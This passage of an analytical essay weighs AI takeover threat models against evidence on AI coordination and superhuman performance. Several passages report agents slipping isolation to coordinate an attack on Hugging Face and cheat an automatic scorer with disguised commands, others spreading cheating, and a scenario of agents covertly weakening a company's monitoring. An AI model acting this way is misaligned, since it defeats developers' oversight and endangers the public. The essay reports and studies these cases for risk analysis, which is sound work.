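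Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would cooperate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reasons for later essays and says little about how they would coordinate, except that they could email each other. This assumption matters most when he considers a balance of power, in which many companies and governments have capable AI and keep each other in check. He replies, much as Alexander and his colleagues do, that this wouldn't help if AI systems had their own aims and joined forces, because only the total numbers and resources on each side would count. That follows from his assumption, but systems built by rival companies for different customers needn't have the same aims, and any that stayed loyal to humans would add to the human side. He makes a good case that human-level ability could be enough for AI systems to overthrow humanity if they acted as a bloc, but leaves open whether they would.

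### Moderate and overwhelming systems

The person who proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence", for a system far smarter than humanity as a whole, worried less about systems that are only smarter than any individual human. They thought people could build such a system without everybody dying. They feared a system that was already overwhelming, or a weaker one that understood its own situation and could use surprise to become overwhelming.

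They also worried about large numbers of moderate, carefully controlled systems, none of which would be a threat alone. If people gave them enough freedom, the systems could remain useful while steering events to gain a little more power each year, without anything like Karnofsky's war.

Others in the debate pointed out that a takeover also depends on society's defences, so no fixed level of ability makes AI dangerous. One suggested talking about "takeover-capable AI" instead, since some people have come to rule large parts of the world despite being only somewhat cleverer than those around them, and only in certain ways. History supports this, but those rulers also needed armies, money and luck, and most equally clever people who wanted power never got it.

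Another participant thought that above some level of intelligence, defences would stop mattering and controlling AI would be basically hopeless. They distinguished such systems from weaker ones that could build them, because the two call for different precautions. People can hope to control the weaker system, so the task is to stop it from building the stronger one without permission. The participant thought it very likely that moderately superhuman systems could build an overwhelming one within months or years if they were given the resources or stole them, but was much less sure that they could do it with very little computing power.

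It is also unclear what counts as one system. A thousand copies of an AI could be counted as a thousand systems or as one large one. One suggestion in the debate was to treat copies as a single system to the extent that they can coordinate. The danger from moderately capable systems would then depend heavily on how well they work together.

### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) separates these two abilities in an economic model. Shane Legg had earlier defined universal intelligence with Hutter. The paper is about companies rather than catastrophes, but it precisely defines the coordination that Karnofsky assumes.

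Competence is skill at productive tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others without losing too much to meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims. Imas and colleagues call AI "supercompetent" if it is better than every person at every productive task. They call it "supercooperative" if output per member keeps rising without limit as a group of AI systems grows. Their main example uses this formula for the output per member of a group of size *m*:

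$$\frac{F}{m} = L\,e^{1.75m/(1+m)}\,(1+m)^{y-1}$$

*L* is the group's competence and *y* is its average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small groups and then levels off. The last factor is the net cost of keeping everyone working together. It shrinks output per member as the group grows, unless *y* is at least 1. Output per member peaks where the two effects balance, which happens when 1.75/(1 + *m*)<sup>2</sup> equals (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*). The best size is therefore

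$$m^{*} = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1$$

| Coordination (*y*) | Best group size | Output per member at that size, if *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 5.8 |

The formula for the best group size doesn't include competence. The average person in the example has a coordination of about 0.78, so AI systems that coordinated equally well would work best in groups of about seven, even if they were a thousand times as competent as people. Systems with modest skills and a coordination above 1 would do best in one giant organisation, as long as there was enough demand for what it made. Karnofsky's population of human-level systems is closer to the second case.

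The model also shows that an AI system can outperform every individual person and still lose to a team of people. In the example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Imas and colleagues measure competence by the harmonic mean, which weak skills drag down, so each person scores only 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so it scores 5 overall. An AI system that scored 3 at both skills would beat each person but lose to the team. Extra copies of the system wouldn't raise its score, because they would all have the same weaknesses.

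Imas and colleagues stress repeatedly that none of this is a forecast. They describe the formula as "a little 'ad hoc'" and use 1.75 only to get concrete numbers. Nobody knows how to measure coordination precisely enough to tell 0.95 from 0.99, although the best size at 0.99 is five times as large as at 0.95.

The formula gives the best size for a company, which stops growing when extra workers no longer pay for themselves, but a group of attackers that only wanted to win could keep adding members. With a coordination of 0.75, a group of a million would produce 0.18 per member, about a fifteenth of what each member of a group of six produces. Its total output would still be about 11,000 times that of the group of six, so a very large group could do harm even if poor coordination made it wasteful.

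### How well AI agents work together

Digital systems can be copied exactly and can share experience easily. These abilities give them an advantage over brains and should also help them work together. Imas and colleagues add that copies of one model can pursue a common goal, while people also look after their own careers.

So far these advantages have helped less than one might expect. In studies cited by Imas and colleagues, groups of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, adding agents made results 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps depend on each other, and uncoordinated groups multiplied errors by up to 17. In tests by the philosopher Toby Ord, output grew with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produced only three to five times as much. If that held for Karnofsky's 317 million copies, they would achieve as much on one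 joint project as 12,000 to 600,000 copies with no coordination losses. This extrapolates far beyond anything Ord tested, but even 12,000 copies would be a sizeable organisation. Imas and colleagues add that Ord's estimate leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner, a main reason to use many agents.

Companies that use AI have a similar problem. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, published in One Useful Thing, the management scholar Ethan Mollick writes that executives keep telling him about teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while their companies as a whole struggle to benefit. These are anecdotes, but they are what one would expect if competence had improved much faster than coordination.

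Several of the worst results for groups of agents date from 2025, and developers have since begun to train agents to work together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, still finds such training hard because agents easily fall back into working separately. Imas and colleagues report that he attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination, and the rest to single agents that can work for longer.

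Alarming evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

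In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had used, says that an attack by AI agents "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover by AI. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and formed teams. About 700 joined the attack, most of them trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat on their test. Some agents risked their own results to help the group. About 7% of the records investigators studied contained commands disguised as other commands.

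There is no scale on which to check that figure, and the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than seize power. Imas and colleagues list the incident among failures of coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs about the scorer and neglected their assigned work. It was certainly a failure from an employer's point of view. But the agents organised themselves against their developer's wishes without anybody asking them to, and Karnofsky's critics could doubt that hundreds of separate agents would ever do that.

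AI systems may not always take the same side. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a Google DeepMind experiment, published in September 2026, in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures and could talk to each other openly. Within an hour some had found a way to cheat, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents then checked the false proofs, warned their peers, organised boycotts and filed complaints, again without human help. This counts against the idea that AI systems would automatically act as a bloc. But it is weak reassurance, because the cheating spread before the resistance formed, and a takeover might not leave time for resistance.

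### Modest systems as a step to stronger ones

People who expect a vast gap can accept most of this evidence and still think modest systems matter chiefly because they could build stronger ones. Cotra's own account of how a takeover might happen partly supports them, since modest agents would start the process and much stronger ones would complete it. She thinks AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months of August 2026. They could then recruit newer, more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gradually gain control of its AI development. By the time they could seize power by force, governments and armed forces might depend on their systems.

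The agents would need to ensure that each stronger model they built shared the group's aims, and people haven't learned how to do that reliably with their own models. A group that couldn't do it might prefer to make more copies of itself. It could still take Karnofsky's route in that case, or if recursive improvement stalled.

If only an overwhelmingly capable AI could cause a catastrophe, and modest systems couldn't build one without human help, people would have time to prepare before anyone came close to building it. Meanwhile, they could use modest systems widely, including to repair software and monitor other AI. The main worry during this period would be that a company or government with sole use of these systems could gain enormous power over everyone else.

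If modest systems could build an overwhelming one, the time to worry would be when they could do AI research with little supervision and had access to a great deal of computing power. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself, which suggests that the first of these conditions hadn't been fully met by autumn 2026. Limits on computing power would help most in this case, because without enough of it a modest system might be unable to build a more powerful one.

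If numbers and coordination are enough, the danger could come earlier, once systems of roughly human ability are numerous, connected and hard to switch off. Tests of one model at a time could miss it. *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes work by five Google DeepMind researchers who suggest that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, which they call "Patchwork AGI". They admit that there is no convincing evidence of such a system yet, but they want developers to test what groups of agents can do and to watch for sudden jumps. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously would find little comfort in proof that machine intelligence would level off just above ours.

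## How far above people performance can go

AI has already passed people at several tasks, and how much it kept improving afterwards is some guide to what might happen at others. The people in these comparisons range from paid volunteers to world champions, and the tasks differ in how far it is possible to outperform them. The unit of measurement also matters, because it can make a huge lead look small or a lucky result look decisive.

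### Measuring a lead

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. The second 400 points multiply the odds by ten, as the first 400 did, but they add only 0.08 to the score. A lead in ability can therefore keep growing long after the results have almost stopped changing.

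Draws can also cap the rating itself. Suppose a grandmaster draws one game in 50 against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player averages 0.99 per game, so its rating settles about 800 points above the grandmaster's and stays there, because a perfect player can't improve.

In forecasting, chance hides most of the difference in skill. If a government has a 70% chance of falling, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected squared error (half the score on Tetlock's scale) of 0.21, while someone who says 60% has an expected error of 0.22. The perfect forecaster does worse whenever the government survives, which happens three times in ten, and would still finish behind about one time in seven after 99 such questions.

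### Chess and Go

In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo points. Today's best chess programs have ratings of around 3,600, while the highest rating any person has reached is Carlsen's 2,882. Taken literally, that gap of about 700 points means that Carlsen at his best would score about two points in 100 games against one of these programs. This estimate is rough because programs are mostly rated on games against each other, so their scale isn't well calibrated against the human one.

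Chess performance has a limit, because perfect play exists even though nobody knows what it is. The best programs draw so many games against each other that computer tournaments start them from lopsided positions, so their results may be close to the best possible. Programs have even less room to improve their results against people. One rated 3,000 points above Carlsen would score only about two more points against him in 100 games than today's programs would.

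Go programs took longer to catch up with people, and then pulled away faster. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one in March 2016. The following year AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. The Elo formula can't convert that result into a rating gap, because no finite gap predicts a 100% score.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing Go well. In the best-known trick, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The trick also worked on other superhuman programs, and human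 experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

The attacker was not stronger than human champions, even though a score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, which would put it far above all of them. Elo ratings assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones, and the attacker broke that assumption.

Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three repairs. They trained the program on hand-built examples of the trap, trained it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and changed the design of its neural network. Some of the repairs stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers, most of which found another version of the same ring trick. A professional who plays ordinary Go against KataGo still loses, but a program can lead normal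 opponents by hundreds of points and still have a weakness that people can exploit once somebody else has found it.

### Mathematics

A test made of problems with known answers can't measure performance beyond a score of 100%, and AI has nearly reached that score on one of the hardest such tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. The problems come from so many specialities that no single mathematician could be expected to answer them all. But specialists wrote them and knew the answers, so the test can't show whether a system is better than specialists at their own subjects.

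Open problems don't have that ceiling. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results by Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

OpenAI backed the ten results with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. That removes the need to trust the model, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten had been peer reviewed. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president had wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found solutions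 that were already published.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* raises a more basic difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success, but it didn't disclose how many. Ten successes in twelve attempts would be a very different achievement from ten in a thousand.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) dealt with this by fixing the list in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty from 652 problems still open in August. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five AI systems each had one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours to find a Lean proof or disproof. They had an offline library of 476,000 papers but no internet access. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the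 68.

The human score on this test is zero because Bloom left out every problem that anybody had solved. This selection favors AI, just as a list of problems that people had solved and AI hadn't would favor people. The problems are also very hard, since mathematicians had solved the easier ones long before.

The two conjectures that Astra solved for $300 each show what AI could do cheaply, rather than the most it could do. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 solved conjectures, including some solved by people and some by AI systems with more money or a different set-up. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with Lean proofs, as Genewein and colleagues note, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reported OpenAI's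 warning that the rest could contain errors.

The most famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

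Claude worked on the proof with Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement, which relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. He found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understood the proof yet.

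That may change fairly soon. The first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines of Lean, but the newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Most of the original length evidently came from how Claude wrote the proof, so this case differs from the 200-terabyte colouring proof, for which nobody has found a short version.

In this case the comparison group was every mathematician who had tried the problem in 167 years, which is about as strong as a comparison group can be. A proof shows that a system, or a system and a mathematician, solved one particular problem. It doesn't measure the size of the lead, because nobody has a scale for comparing the Riemann Hypothesis with Erdős problems. Mathematics as a whole has no ceiling, because there are always more theorems to prove.

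### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of an AI win that season at 15%.

The Cup is weak evidence that AI forecasts better than the best people. The people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and a season has only about fifty questions, which leaves a lot to luck. One man built the winning program in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This means either that he is very good at building such programs or that the rankings are a poor measure of skill.

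Metaculus also runs a stricter contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best programs, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, the programs trailed by about 20 points per question on the site's scoring scale. In spring 2026, over 99 questions, they trailed by only 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference shrank to 0.26 in summer. Neither the spring nor the summer difference is statistically significant. If results varied as much from question to question as they did in spring, Metaculus would need roughly 800 questions to confirm a lead of 1.25.

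Individual professionals held out for longer. In spring nine of the ten scored higher than every single program, and in summer four still did.

A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on current questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the people in the study had worked mostly alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but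 its objection is fair.

Good Judgment also suspects some systems of copying market prices. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 entrants on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price. The prices may already have been close to the best forecast anyone could make, or there may have been too few questions to reveal a small advantage.

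A small advantage can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a market prices an event at 60% and a forecaster knows that the true chance is 70%, the same gap that added only 0.01 to the squared error. If the forecaster stakes a quarter of their money on each such bet, it typically grows by about 2.2% per bet, and 500 bets turn $35 into about $1.7 million before fees. One developer of a forecasting program did turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. However, that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and accounts that lost their $35 don't get written about. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports that the developer told him he couldn't repeat the result because his program had already taken the easy money.

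Part of the programs' advantage is speed. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the same developer's firm writes that an AI system does a week's research in half an hour. For one question, it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Where a person would have to rely on judgement, it can therefore look up how often similar events have happened. Programs seem to be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in November 2026 specialists still thought AI was worse at these than the best superforecasters.

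So far the results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, but they also fit a steady improvement that happens to be passing the human level in 2026. Alexander expects it to become clear within two years which explanation is right.

### Persuasion

The other task in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is persuasion, where AI has a clear lead, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The table shows the average shift in agreement compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

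| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI's lead over them was still larger than their own 3.6-point lead over members of the public. No individual was reliably more persuasive than the AI systems were on average.

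Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and by restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, though their own improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers also limited the AI to about 50 words per reply and made it wait about 90 seconds before answering, as the debaters typically did. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

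Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it had to write at human speed. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In Bostrom's terms, this is an advantage in speed rather than quality.

Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the claims from 12 to 37 added about four points. Adding another four points would take about 110 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every eight seconds, and few people could read that fast attentively. A system with better arguments might persuade people more without making more claims, but the experiments don't show that current systems have better arguments than debaters do.

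The listener limits persuasion too. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it, partly because the second group had less room to move. The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later. The shift from talking to AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from talking to people from 7.3 to 0.4.

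In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The fundraisers' firm had raised money for that charity for years, although its staff were used to talking to people rather than typing. Like the earlier charity experiments, this one didn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests.

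### Open-ended research

People still outperform AI at research in which nobody has specified what the answer should look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues chose two good unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results.

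The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. Most of the work used Claude Opus 4.8, and a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own. Still, the agents could learn from many examples in published AI research, and they had enough time to write and run all the code they needed.

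The result doesn't show how much room there is above human researchers, because no system has matched them yet. There is no obvious ceiling either, since somebody can nearly always ask a better question. Progress above the human level would also be hard to measure, because the graders would have to recognise research that is better than their own.

### Whether progress slows near the human level

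AI progress did not slow down when it reached human ability, as it should have if human ability were a natural stopping point. In chess, AI's lead over the world champion grew from about 60 rating points to about 700 in under thirty years. In Go, a program beat a top professional, and less than two years later a newer program beat that one. In mathematics, AI went from failing nearly all of the Tier 4 problems to helping prove the Riemann Hypothesis in sixteen months.

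Forecasting is the only field here where progress may have slowed near the human level. The programs gained about 19 points on the professionals between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but only one more by the summer. The slowdown could be due to chance in which questions were asked, since neither the spring gap nor the summer gap between programs and professionals is distinguishable from zero. If it is real, it could mean that both already forecast nearly as well as the events allow, or that programs trained on human writing have learned what people know about forecasting and little more.

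One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at how a system improves. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and a program that writes proofs can use Lean to check them at once, so neither needs to learn from a person who is better than it is. Forecasting programs can practise on past events if their developers hide everything after a certain date. The developers can repeat this with different instructions as often as they like, but history contains a limited number of elections and wars. A program that levelled off for lack of practice should improve with a better source of it, whereas one that had reached the limit of predictability would not.

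AI ability is uneven within fields as well as between them. In the spring contest, the programs did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small. Different systems also lead in different fields. A chess program rated 3,600 can't forecast an election, and KataGo can't raise money for charity, so their leads can't be combined as a measure of what one system can do.

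General models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra come closer to outperforming people in several areas at once. They have done best where a computer can check the answer, as Cunningham and colleagues expected, but persuasion is an exception. The AI beat the debaters by writing more arguments, and no computer checked whether those arguments were good. Speed could also give AI a lead in other work that is hard to check, provided the work needs more output. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test could write code far faster than the papers' authors, but they still didn't reach an answer.

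## How much a lead in ability buys

In most of the contests described so far, people and machines started on equal terms. An AI system in conflict with people might start far behind, with less money, less equipment and fewer allies. It is hard to measure in politics or war how much extra ability it takes to make up for such a shortage. Chess players can measure it, because a stronger player can give "odds" by starting without one of their pieces.

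### Chess with missing pieces

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself. On the website Lichess, volunteers run versions of it that start without a knight, a rook or a queen. By December 2025, these versions had played more than a million games.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an unusually strict test. In November 2025, strong players competed for prize money at a club, where the organisers could rule out cheating. Each player had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, often with several games going at once, and started 31 of the games without a rook. It won 18 of those, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2,166. That score corresponds to a rating of about 2,320, enough for the title two steps below grandmaster. Leela's performance may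 have been even better, because many of the players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their official ratings.

The other results in the table come from shorter games. The result against top-50 grandmasters appears in the same article. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs, reported the rest in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and in two forum threads, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

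| Leela starts without | Time per player | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Alexei Sarana, a top grandmaster | 12.5–0.5 |
| A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Hikaru Nakamura, a top grandmaster | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2,714 | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | Jerusalem players, average rating 2,166 | 22–9 |
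| A queen, but the opponent has no queen's knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Jeffery Xiong, blitz rating over 2,700 | 14–20 |
| A queen | 5 minutes + 3 seconds | Levy Rozman, an international master | 2–3 |

Thinking time matters about as much as material. Without a rook, Leela performs at about 2,900 in blitz but only about 2,300 when people have hours to think. Kaufman estimates that in a slow game, a player rated about 2,400 would score evenly against Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2,600 against Leela without a knight. The best programs are rated around 3,600 with all their pieces, so losing a rook lowers their performance by very roughly 1,200 points in slow chess and 700 in blitz.

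The people who lost in Jerusalem mostly didn't make obvious blunders. Leela kept the positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. Nobody won a rook-odds game there with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with more than 90%.

### Playing for mistakes

An ordinary chess program judges each move by the strongest reply to it. If *v*(*a*, *r*) is the program's chance of winning after its move *a* and the reply *r*, it chooses the move with the highest value of

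$$\min_r v(a,r)$$

This works well from a level position. From a lost one, every move loses against perfect replies, so the calculation gives the program little reason to prefer a difficult position to an easy one. Against a person it should weight each reply by the probability *p* that the person will play it:

$$\sum_r p(r)\,v(a,r)$$

Suppose a quiet move gives the program a 5% chance of winning if the opponent finds the best reply and 10% otherwise, while a trap gives it 1% and 60%. A program that assumes perfect replies plays the quiet move. But if the opponent finds the best reply only 70% of the time, the program wins 6.5% of the time with the quiet move and nearly 19% with the trap. The trap is the better choice unless the opponent finds the best reply more than about 93% of the time.

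*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) builds a similar idea into the way Leela looks ahead. The usual method spends more and more of its effort on the opponent's best replies as it finds them. Joshi's method stops doing this after a set number of looks and then considers the opponent's replies, including mistakes, in fixed proportions, while it continues to improve its own side's moves.

Joshi tested both methods against a fixed opponent, with each method playing without its queen. The usual method won 35% of its games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. With more calculation it came closer to assuming a perfect opponent, which made it play worse against an imperfect one. Joshi's method won 58% at 800 positions and 82% at 20,000.

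Training specifically for odds games also helped. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that ordinary Leela networks' play worsened quickly as more pieces were removed. They sometimes seemed to play as if their missing bishops were still on the board. The volunteers now use networks trained for odds. Much of Leela's success with fewer pieces therefore comes from familiarity with unusual positions and a good model of a weaker opponent, not just from general playing strength.

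People can adapt too. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela started without a queen and the player without a knight. Several grandmasters failed, and Xiong had a losing record on his first day before he won. He said many fast practice games against Leela had helped.

### What chess leaves out

In chess, both sides know the rules, see every piece and choose from the same kinds of move, and a program can practise on an exact copy of the game. An AI system that tried to seize a power grid or a government would have no exact copy of the defenders to practise on, and it might get only one attempt.

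People playing chess also give up some of their best defences. They can't add another rook, leave a losing position without losing, or consult a chess program of their own. Any good free chess program would easily beat Leela if it started a rook ahead. The result of a real conflict would therefore depend heavily on whether people had other AI systems they could trust.

Other differences between chess and the real world favour the machine. Karnofsky's population of AI workers could earn money to replace lost resources, copy themselves and persuade opponents to change sides. Leela can't do any of these things in a chess game. Nobody knows all the rules of the real world, as players do in chess, so an attacker might also exploit a software flaw or a fact of chemistry unknown to the defenders.

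The odds games show that a large material advantage doesn't guarantee safety against a much better player, especially when decisions have to be quick. They can't show how much money or how many soldiers a given lead in ability would offset. They do suggest that slowing things down is a defence. Strong players beat Leela by exchanging pieces until the position was simple, and extra time helped them do it.

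### More code, but not much more software

Most work has no opponent, but the output of one step must still go through other steps before anyone benefits. Software is the best place to look for this effect, because programmers adopted AI early and websites record what they produce.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The estimates below combine three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

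| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step because people still have to decide what to build, review changes and prepare releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are very poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of 0.25, which corresponds to *ρ* = −3 in the formula behind the bottleneck calculation. At that value, if the fixed part has a weight of one fifth, the productivity of the whole process can't double, however much the rest improves.

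They also looked at four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of those apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. Total use is also hard to raise, since people have limited time for apps and a better app may replace a worse one. The figures exclude software that companies write for themselves.

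He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many changes within a year. The engineers had AI tools without budget limits. The firm reached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44 changes, up from 21 before the announcement.

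Other things also changed over those months, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer collections of code but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the firm was so favourable to AI, the researchers consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than an average.

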